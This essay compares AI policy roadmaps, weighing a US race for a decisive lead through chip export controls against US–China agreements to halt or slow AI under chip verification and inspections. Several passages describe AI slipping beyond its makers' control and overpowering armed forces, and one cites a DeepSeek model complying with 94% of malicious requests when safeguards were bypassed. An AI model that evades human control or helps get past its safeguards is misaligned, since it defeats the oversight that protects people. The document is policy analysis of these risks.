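# Conflicting Early Steps in Plans to Win the AI Race and Plans to Restrain It

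## Two kinds of AI roadmap and how their early steps can conflict

A roadmap for advanced AI sets out, in order, what governments and companies should do before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Roadmaps differ most in where they end. A race-to-lead roadmap ends with one country or alliance, typically the United States and its allies, holding a large and lasting lead in AI. A coordination roadmap ends with an international agreement that slows, caps or halts AI development and includes checks on compliance. Both call for government action in the next few years, and some of the actions are incompatible.

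Chips are the clearest case. Training and running leading AI models takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A government that wants to win tries to keep the best of those chips out of China. The United States already does so through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology to named countries. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) supported the controls as one way to keep American models ahead. The controls cover the most advanced American AI chips and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

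A government that wants to restrain AI, rather than win the race, needs China to account for all its chips and let foreign inspectors into the buildings that house them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes one such proposal, in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors may visit. These are verification measures, which let each party check that the others are keeping an agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, describes the purpose of verification as letting countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them.

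Denying China chips makes chips harder to count. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, judges that chip controls probably help a plan built on an American lead, at least if very powerful AI is close, because they deny China a significant amount of compute. But they also reward smuggling, which makes an agreement harder to carry out. The proposal that Astral Codex Ten describes relies on chip companies' customer records to find chips outside the giant data centres, and smugglers keep the real buyers out of those records. Controls also push China to make its own chips, which don't appear in American sellers' records. By Chan's figures, domestic products made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

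Inspections meant to restrain AI can also conflict with a plan to win the race. They have to be mutual, so Chinese auditors would enter American data centres. One reason the proposal gives for expecting China to accept is that it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Someone working towards an American lead would see that as a reason to refuse.

### Backcasting, or planning from the end

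Disagreements like this one arise because people write roadmaps by choosing a desired future and reasoning back to the steps needed now. Energy planners named this method backcasting, but the idea is older. In 1967 Erich Jantsch distinguished exploratory forecasting from normative forecasting, which sets a goal for technology, as the Apollo space programme did. In the 1970s Amory Lovins used a method he called "backwards-looking-analysis" to develop "soft energy" paths, an alternative course for energy policy. John B. Robinson credited that work when he coined the term in *Energy backcasting* (1982). In the method described there, planners first set policy goals and then determine how a country could meet them. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and applied it to national problems of environment and development.

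Planners wanted such a method because ordinary scenarios project current trends forward. In a review of British energy scenarios, Mander (2008) contrasts backcasting with prospective scenarios, which extend key drivers to see where they lead. Extending the existing trend gives little help with a problem like climate change, where the trend itself has to change. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar case for AI, arguing that nobody can regulate or even react sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for.

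The planner starts from the end state and asks what would already have to be true for it to happen, then asks the same of each earlier stage until the answer is something a government can do this year. This produces a list of milestones, which are dated or ordered steps that must each come before the next.

An agreement under which the United States and China train advanced AI only within set limits will last only if each is sure that the other is not exceeding them. That requires nearly all the chips on both sides to be in known places, under some form of monitoring. Before monitoring can start, each government has to be willing to list its chips and their locations and let the other check the list. The first steps are therefore declarations and visits. Marsh suggests a modest opening deal of this sort, in which the two countries show each other their progress in AI and verify each other's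 large data centres, without yet limiting anything.

A roadmap for winning the AI race aims for an American lead large enough that no rival can catch up in time to matter. To hold that lead, American companies must be able to train and run much more AI than Chinese ones. That requires an advantage in compute, which lasts only while China can neither buy the best chips nor make them. So the first step is to tighten controls on chips and on the machines that produce them. Chan reports that the controls have made large-scale compute harder for Chinese labs to get and have slowed Chinese AI in the near term. Differences in spending widen the gap. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The case that controls will keep China from making the best chips itself is weaker, since Chan also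 expects them to speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term.

Both chains can be sound even when their first steps conflict, because each link is only a claim that "to have this, we first need that". The links do not show that either end state is the right one, or that the first step does no harm elsewhere.

A little notation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that tighter chip controls raise the chance of a decisive lead by *a* and lower the chance of a working agreement by *b*. Leaving other effects aside, the controls are worth having only if

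*a* × (value of the lead) > *b* × (value of the agreement).

Each value here means how much better that end state is than what would happen without it. Two people who accept the same *a* and *b* may still disagree because one fears Chinese dominance more and the other fears losing control of AI more. They may also agree about the values but disagree about the facts. Even the sign of *b* is uncertain. If Washington wants a deal and Beijing is stalling, a stronger American position might persuade Beijing to negotiate, in which case *b* would be negative and the conflict would disappear. If both already want a deal, making the race safer for the United States could leave fewer terms that suit both sides. Marsh considers both cases plausible and reports that people at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the post, disagree about whether the controls are good or bad.

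Backcasting also has a weakness that matters more for AI than it did for energy. Planning backward from one end state doesn't show what the first steps will do if that end state never arrives. Over the decades Robinson considered, a country could notice that it was heading somewhere else and change course. Milestones in AI roadmaps are at most a few years apart, so an early step taken for the wrong plan may still be affecting events when the important decisions come.

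### The four plans of the AI Futures Project

People use "racing" and "coordinating" loosely, often with different governments, companies and motives in mind. Marsh sets out a scheme that the AI Futures Project had been using internally to sort the different meanings. Its four plans differ in who controls the pace of development and how that party uses that control. In the table, "alignment" means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

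| Plan | Who controls the pace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: international agreement | Governments, chiefly the United States and China | They agree to slow development, and each verifies that the other is not training models beyond the agreement |
| B: government-backed lead | The US government, without a strong international agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year, working with willing AI projects and sabotaging unwilling ones, then spends the lead on alignment research |
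| C: company-led slowdown | One or more leading companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment | They gather as much compute and power as they can, to buy time for alignment work later |
| D: unrestrained race | Private companies competing to be first | The leading company is unconcerned about alignment; a handful of employees work on the risks, with little or no government oversight |

Plan A is a coordination roadmap. Plan B is the nearest of the four to a race-to-lead roadmap, but it fits only roughly, because it calls for using up the lead ("burning the lead") and many people who want an American lead want to keep it. Marsh's post also expresses a preference among the plans. Marsh ranks Plan A as much safer than Plan B, and Plan B as safer than C or D, and recommends policies on that basis. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which Plan A succeeds, compares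 Plan A with four alternatives instead of three.

The likelihood of each plan matters as much as its merits when choosing early steps. Marsh thought C or D the most likely and A the least. *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, gives it a 3 to 15% chance of happening and gives Plan D, the most likely path, 25 to 50%, according to Timewell (2026). These ranges are wide and rest on judgment, but even by these estimates, Plan A's first steps, if taken at all, will be taken in a world that is probably heading for a different outcome. A policy that helps only if Plan A succeeds is therefore a poor bet. One that also does some good under B, C or D is easier to defend, and Marsh chose the post's main recommendations partly for that reason.

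### Where things stand in December 2026

Estimates of the American lead vary with the test. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. It ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the index in late October to add real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The revision partly explains the smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), which on 9 October put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. The revised index is probably the better guide here, since both kinds of roadmap are concerned with AI that can do long research and engineering jobs. In April,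 Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put them up to nine months behind, which is still less than the year that Plan B requires.

The current gap between American and Chinese AI may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If the second part is large, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would have more room for caution than the gap in months implies. If it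 is small, China would keep catching up while American companies slowed down.

Forecasts of how soon all this will matter became much shorter in November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's expectations had hardly changed. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually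 all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated, openly as a guess, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI doing research work. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. METR removed from the public report the evidence that growth in training compute cannot explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations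 give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) collects other forecasts revised after METR's report, along with the views of many sceptics.

If the forecast is even roughly right, there may not be time to follow one roadmap for a few years and then switch. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. In *AI 2040*, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029, about two years after its creators now expect the superhuman researcher. Official contact has only begun. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up an incident channel, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Marsh argues that waiting makes inspection harder, because China is making more of its own chips and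 the world's stock of compute keeps growing, so inspectors who start later will have more to find.

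## The case for building a decisive national lead

People who want an American lead also think time is short, but they conclude that the United States should use that time to pull ahead. Their fullest roadmap is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026). It expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and describes two ways that year could look. In the good scenario, democracies are well ahead and set the rules. In the bad one, China is only a few months behind, puts AI to use faster, and sells cheap systems around the world.

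Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests that one side can win for good. Anthropic instead describes an open-ended contest for advantage. It wants a lead that is decisive only in the sense that China couldn't close it while the rules are being written.

### Working back from 2028

The end state is an American lead of 12 to 24 months that is still growing. If American labs made a leap in 2028, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030.

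A lead of that size requires a large advantage in compute. Anthropic doesn't calculate how large, but a figure from Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, allows a rough estimate. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of AI about every eight months. Take a rival that learns the new methods at once but has only 1/*r* of the leader's compute and cannot get more. It will match today's best model after

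8 × log₂ *r* months.

A 12-month lead then needs a ratio of about 2.8 to 1, and a 24-month lead needs 8 to 1. The required ratio is higher if the rival is also adding chips or if methods improve faster than Egan's figure. Anthropic cites an estimate of roughly 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its controls, so the target is at least plausible.

Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to two workarounds. Chinese labs obtain American compute by smuggling chips and renting them in data centres abroad, and they copy American models through distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. Without these, Anthropic argues, the gap in compute would become a gap in models. Three steps for the present follow:

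1. **Close the loopholes in chip controls.** This means more money for enforcement, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment and its servicing, and a law on remote access, because current law covers selling a chip but not renting time on it. The House of Representatives passed a remote-access bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by May.
2. **Stop distillation.** Congress could make clear that the practice is illegal, and American labs could share information about attacks with each other and with the government.
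3. **Export American AI.** Countries that build on American chips and models give Chinese companies fewer places to sell.

The argument depends on the claim about workarounds, and so on how much Chinese capability really comes from the United States, which tilmanr and Schaeffer wanted to measure. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that most of it does, since researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and labs everywhere distil each other's models. Graylin also points out that the gap between the two countries' models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. That trend weakened Anthropic's case in the spring, but the November estimate of a gap of up to nine months supports it. Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls.

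### How the White House and David Feith differ from Anthropic

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* came out ten months before Anthropic's paper. Two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, wrote it with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On the plan's website, the government says the country is in a race for "global dominance", in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

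The government and Anthropic support many of the same measures. The government proposes new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, location checks on advanced chips, and export packages that bundle hardware, models and software for allies. But it regards slow adoption by large organisations as the main obstacle to getting the benefits of AI, whereas Anthropic ranks the quality of the models above everything else. The government also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic criticises Chinese labs for doing this because users can then remove the safeguards. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, while the government's chapter on diplomacy is about recruiting allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

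David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, made a narrower case in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He argued that compute will probably decide the contest and that the administration was letting the US advantage slip. The administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025 and of the stronger H200 that December. It had also shelved a rule covering the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

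Feith's early steps are six bills that separately target direct chip sales to China, smuggling, remote chip rental, exports of chipmaking equipment, distillation, and Chinese tools in American chip factories. Feith thinks equipment may matter most because it lets China make its own chips in the future, while buying chips gives it compute only now. Feith sets no size or date for the lead and proposes no talks with Beijing. All three plans leave AI development to private companies.

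### Authoritarian control of AI

Anthropic wants democracies to lead mainly because of what the Chinese Communist Party could do with AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. AI could remove that limit. Feith says a government could combine voice recordings, biometric scans, location, purchases, and medical records to follow one person. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and mass data collection on a scale that human officers alone could not manage.

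The argument also has a military side. The Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In April Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

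The danger is real, but a lead deals with only part of it. The system in Xinjiang did not need the world's best models, and a lead of 12 to 24 months will only delay when Chinese police get the capabilities of those models. The lead therefore does little for people in China. It does more for other countries, particularly in cybersecurity, where it lets defenders repair their software before attackers have the same tools.

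Anthropic also fears that China will spread repression by exporting AI. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who reviews the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares this fear to American officials' mistaken belief that the internet would make China, Russia and Iran freer. He cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see just as little reason to expect Chinese networks to make other governments more repressive.

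Another difficulty is that whoever builds AI powerful enough to justify the fear may not be able to control it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it comes to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Someone who takes that concern seriously will value a lead mainly for its effect on safety.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

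Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead does a good deal for safety because it removes the pressure of close competition. When a rival is close behind, companies feel pushed to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

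Those figures are a good reason not to want Chinese labs in front, but they don't show that a close Chinese rival makes American labs careless. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading American companies are much closer to each other than to any Chinese lab. A two-year lead over China would not change the race among them. Even in Anthropic's good scenario, the frontier is shared by several labs, all American.

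Theory is also inconclusive. Ding's newsletter cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI. If the teams' progress is private information, adding another team makes things worse when capability is low and better when it is higher.

Anthropic's chief executive has since moved some way towards this criticism. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" and calls for slower progress in capabilities. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democracies agree among themselves, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. But some of the company limits would need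 government support because of legal obstacles. Companies would not need an agreement if being ahead were enough to make them slow down.

Some caution is also possible without a 12-month lead. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Each of these delays is shorter than the current lead. Some people who want to win oppose even a modest slowdown, as the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, shows.

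The safety argument therefore holds in a weaker form than the one Anthropic made in May. A lead makes it easier for companies or governments to be cautious, but they still have to choose to be.

### Whether a compute advantage compounds

The most ambitious argument is that a lead in compute reinforces itself. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better methods, which get more out of every chip. Once AI does part of the research, extra chips also add research labor. In Anthropic's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and from there into a durable lead. Egan described much the same cycle in 2025. If this is right, small differences now will become large ones by 2028, and early chip controls matter far more than their immediate effect suggests.

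AI is certainly doing more of the research. By the company's own estimate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But a faster leader pulls away only if the follower does not speed up as well. Suppose the United States is *L* years ahead at the old pace of progress, and that American and Chinese labs now move at *u* and *c* times that pace. One year later the lead, in years, is

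(*L* + *u* − *c*) / *c*.

The upper estimate of the current gap gives *L* as nine months, and Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the speed-up from AI gives *u* as 1.7. If Chinese labs stay at the old pace, the lead grows to about 17 months in a year, well inside Anthropic's target range. If they reach 1.4, a little over half of the American speed-up, the lead is still nine months. The argument therefore depends on keeping Chinese labs from speeding up too, and they can speed up their research with their own models or with American ones.

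Rivals can also learn the methods. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could speed up other AI developers. This precaution is sensible, and it shows that the company thinks a rival could use what it knows.

Anthropic's account of where progress comes from has shifted too. In May it credited most past gains in capability to using more compute. In December, its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have dominated in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The need for chips to discover new methods supports the argument, but a country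 that stole or copied those methods could get a long way with fewer chips. Compounding would then depend at least as much on how well American labs guard their secrets as on export controls.

### The objection that adoption sets the pace

Some critics accept that the United States could build a long lead in models but deny that this lead would be decisive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast it changes society will depend more on human and organisational change than on model capability. They give the example of drug development, where AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years and someone has to redesign them before patients benefit.

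The same reasoning applies to national power. If armies and industries need a decade to reorganise around AI, a model that arrives a year earlier makes little difference. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Graylin cites a recent case in which American forces reportedly planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old Claude model, partly because certifying a newer one for secret work can take over a year. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make attempts to keep them from a rival less effective.

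One of Anthropic's replies is that its plan already includes adoption. It counts adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as areas of competition alongside model quality, and it warns that China could come out ahead with slightly worse models by using them better. The US government goes further and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. Ding thinks China has no advantage in adoption, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, near-equality in models would be less dangerous than Anthropic's bad scenario suggests.

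The other reply is that some uses need hardly any adoption. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding answers that the evidence for this comes from drone development in Ukraine and that people have exaggerated AI's role there. The claim is much stronger for software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This didn't require reorganising a whole economy, and neither would an intelligence agency's search for ways to break in.

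AI research is the other likely exception, because the lab that builds a model can use it immediately. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this has gone very far. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had produced from open-ended research. But those tests measured whether agents could do the whole job alone, and a lab can speed up a great deal while people still choose the questions and check the results.

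The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that a year's lead in models brings a year's lead in wealth or military strength. It is weaker in fields where a small organisation can act on a new capability at once, such as hacking and AI research. Those are also the fields where a lead could become decisive before the rest of society noticed. Ding points out that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, which weakens the case for chip controls.

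### The milestones, and what follows the lead

Anthropic's roadmap is more specific than the other two, but few of its steps have both a date and a clear measure.

| Milestone | Date | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| American models 12 to 24 months ahead | 2028 | Time between American and Chinese models of equal ability, which varies with the test |
| A wider gap in compute | No target date | Chip production, plus estimates of smuggled and rented chips |
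| Chip loopholes closed | Decisions in 2026 | Laws passed and smuggling reduced |
| Distillation stopped | None | Accounts caught; labs cannot count those they miss |
| American AI exported | None | Sales and use abroad |

Compute is the easiest part of a national lead to count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes it as the main unit for measuring the whole competition. The paper also warns analysts against measuring what is easy to quantify instead of what matters, and compute carries some of that risk. The past two years have shown that a wide gap in chips does not prove a wide gap in models. Even the chip count is uncertain. Feith cites estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025.

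Anthropic says less about what comes after 2028. It expects a leading United States to attract more allies, which would enlarge both the market for American AI and the group of countries setting its rules, and it expects scientific talent to keep moving to where the best models are. Washington would also gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic believes safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, but it doesn't specify what the United States should ask for or offer in return. Feith's recommendations end with preserving the advantage.

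None of the three plans sets a point at which the lead is large enough or the controls can end. Without one, the United States would have to stay ahead indefinitely. Anthropic warns of the alternative, a 2028 in which China has nearly caught up, but does not say what a government should do if that happens.

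## The case for an international agreement to hold AI back

In Anthropic's plan, the main danger is a close contest with China. People who want an international agreement worry more about the AI that the winner would have built. They argue that if nobody can reliably control superintelligence, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else, and a lead is useful only for the extra time it provides. Two groups have developed detailed roadmaps based on this view. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, describes a deal under which AI keeps improving, but slowly enough that superintelligence arrives in 2040.

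### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that AI companies are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. A model's behaviour emerges from automated training that sets billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can yet give a model a particular goal by adjusting those numbers. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments already strictly regulate nuclear plants to guard against far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A poll can't establish how likely extinction is, but the argument requires only that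 the chance not be tiny.

A halt by one country would not last. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries stopped together but let everyone else carry on, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. So they want a worldwide coalition run by a small Executive Council, which can change the rules quickly. The United States and China would be its only members at first, though it could later admit other states with power over AI.

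The main rule limits how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring, and below 10²² training would be unrestricted. The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Kaplan's upper bound for most Claude models released in 2026 is a hundred times the limit.

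To enforce the agreement, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and gather them at sites where inspectors have continuing physical access. Outside those sites, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This cap fits the training limits well, because if each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the amount of computation that requires approval and about two years to reach the amount that is banned. People could keep using existing models.

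A limit on operations would not hold for long by itself, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of AI fall by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore do what today takes

10²⁴ × 3ⁿ

operations, which passes 10²⁶ soon after the fourth year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' ordinary progress in one step.

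Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more capable general AI, along with research that would help people evade inspection. They would not restrict specific applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is still the hardest part of the agreement to police, since a few people with little equipment can come up with a good idea. Inspectors might catch them later if a permitted training run used a method that wasn't on the approved list.

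Under this agreement, the United States would keep its export controls but redirect them at countries that stayed out. Coalition members, China included, would deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment. If members caught a country working towards superintelligence, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The halt would end when the danger had passed. Possible conditions include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, broad agreement that its methods work for superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it carefully. Scher and colleagues think five years might be too short. They admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit no government is ready to sign, so they include a staged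 version that begins with confidence-building measures.

### Plan A in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't expect it to happen, and tries to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario year by year. AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China, whose leaders fear both runaway AI and what the United States might do with AI. China accepts the deal.

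The first measures are crude so that each side can check them quickly. Large data-centre owners and chip factories publish their big purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s. Analysts in many countries compare the lists, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Meanwhile, nobody trains new models. Companies keep running existing models while technicians fit the data centres with devices that confirm no training is happening.

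Training resumes in 2030 under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build and sell the models, and other countries accept the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The ceiling rises until 2035, when the best AI matches top human experts in every field. The ceiling then stays fixed for about five years while people work on alignment with that AI's help. In 2040 regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

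Throughout, the governments encourage companies to improve AI by adding compute rather than by finding better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked. They also build new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, within reach of the other side's army, so that whoever broke the deal to race ahead would lose much of the compute needed to do so. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese chips in Canada, but China would destroy the chips first. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

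### A halt or a managed climb

Both roadmaps begin by counting chips, stopping large training runs and admitting inspectors. They part over what should happen next.

The AI Futures Project wants to resume advancing AI after a pause because it doubts that any deal would last. Astral Codex Ten points to nuclear arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow survived for decades, but Russia and the United States stopped observing the last one over the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer halt also gives cheats more time. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government training AI on hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, but MIRI has an even longer halt in mind. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to develop dangerous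 AI, and inspections would then stop working.

A halt would also slow alignment research, because researchers would have only today's models to study and to help them. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. If it did, the race would restart with less safety work done than under Plan A.

Scher and colleagues regard Plan A's use of expert-level AI for alignment research as a gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and systems that could solve it may be too dangerous to build. Nobody can reliably predict the level at which AI becomes dangerous, so a government that keeps raising the ceiling may discover that level only after passing it. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AI on alignment to convince themselves of wrong answers. But in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction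 for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Soares also says that trying Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a full halt.

A halt succeeds if the deal lasts longer than alignment would take without stronger AI. A managed climb to stronger AI can succeed with a shorter deal, provided that AI is safe to use and its advice is sound. Nobody knows well whether these conditions would hold, and the AI Futures Project says a halt might be the better plan. It also grants that a simple ban is harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong.

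MIRI would forbid research on better general AI, while the AI Futures Project would have companies publish nearly all of it, so that rivals and auditors can check how each model was trained and no company can pull far ahead in secret. But publishing the methods would also make them available to anyone with hidden chips, which MIRI's ban is meant to prevent.

### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat itself

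Neither roadmap offers much to a reader who thinks alignment is manageable and China is the greater threat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) was written for that reader. The title refers to calls for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, such as the one a US congressional commission made in November 2024. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what someone must believe to want such a programme, and work out what follows.

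1. Superintelligence gives the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The jump in power must be sudden, or rivals would keep up. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, or they could still threaten to retaliate.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise they would have no reason to race.
3. A rival that is falling behind will therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. It may attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.
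4. If the project survives, its makers have built something that can overpower a superpower's armed forces. If they lose control of it, it can overpower theirs. The sudden jump that makes superintelligence decisive also leaves the least time to learn how to control it.
5. If they do keep control, the few people in charge gain the same advantage over their own country. American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect, would probably not survive that.

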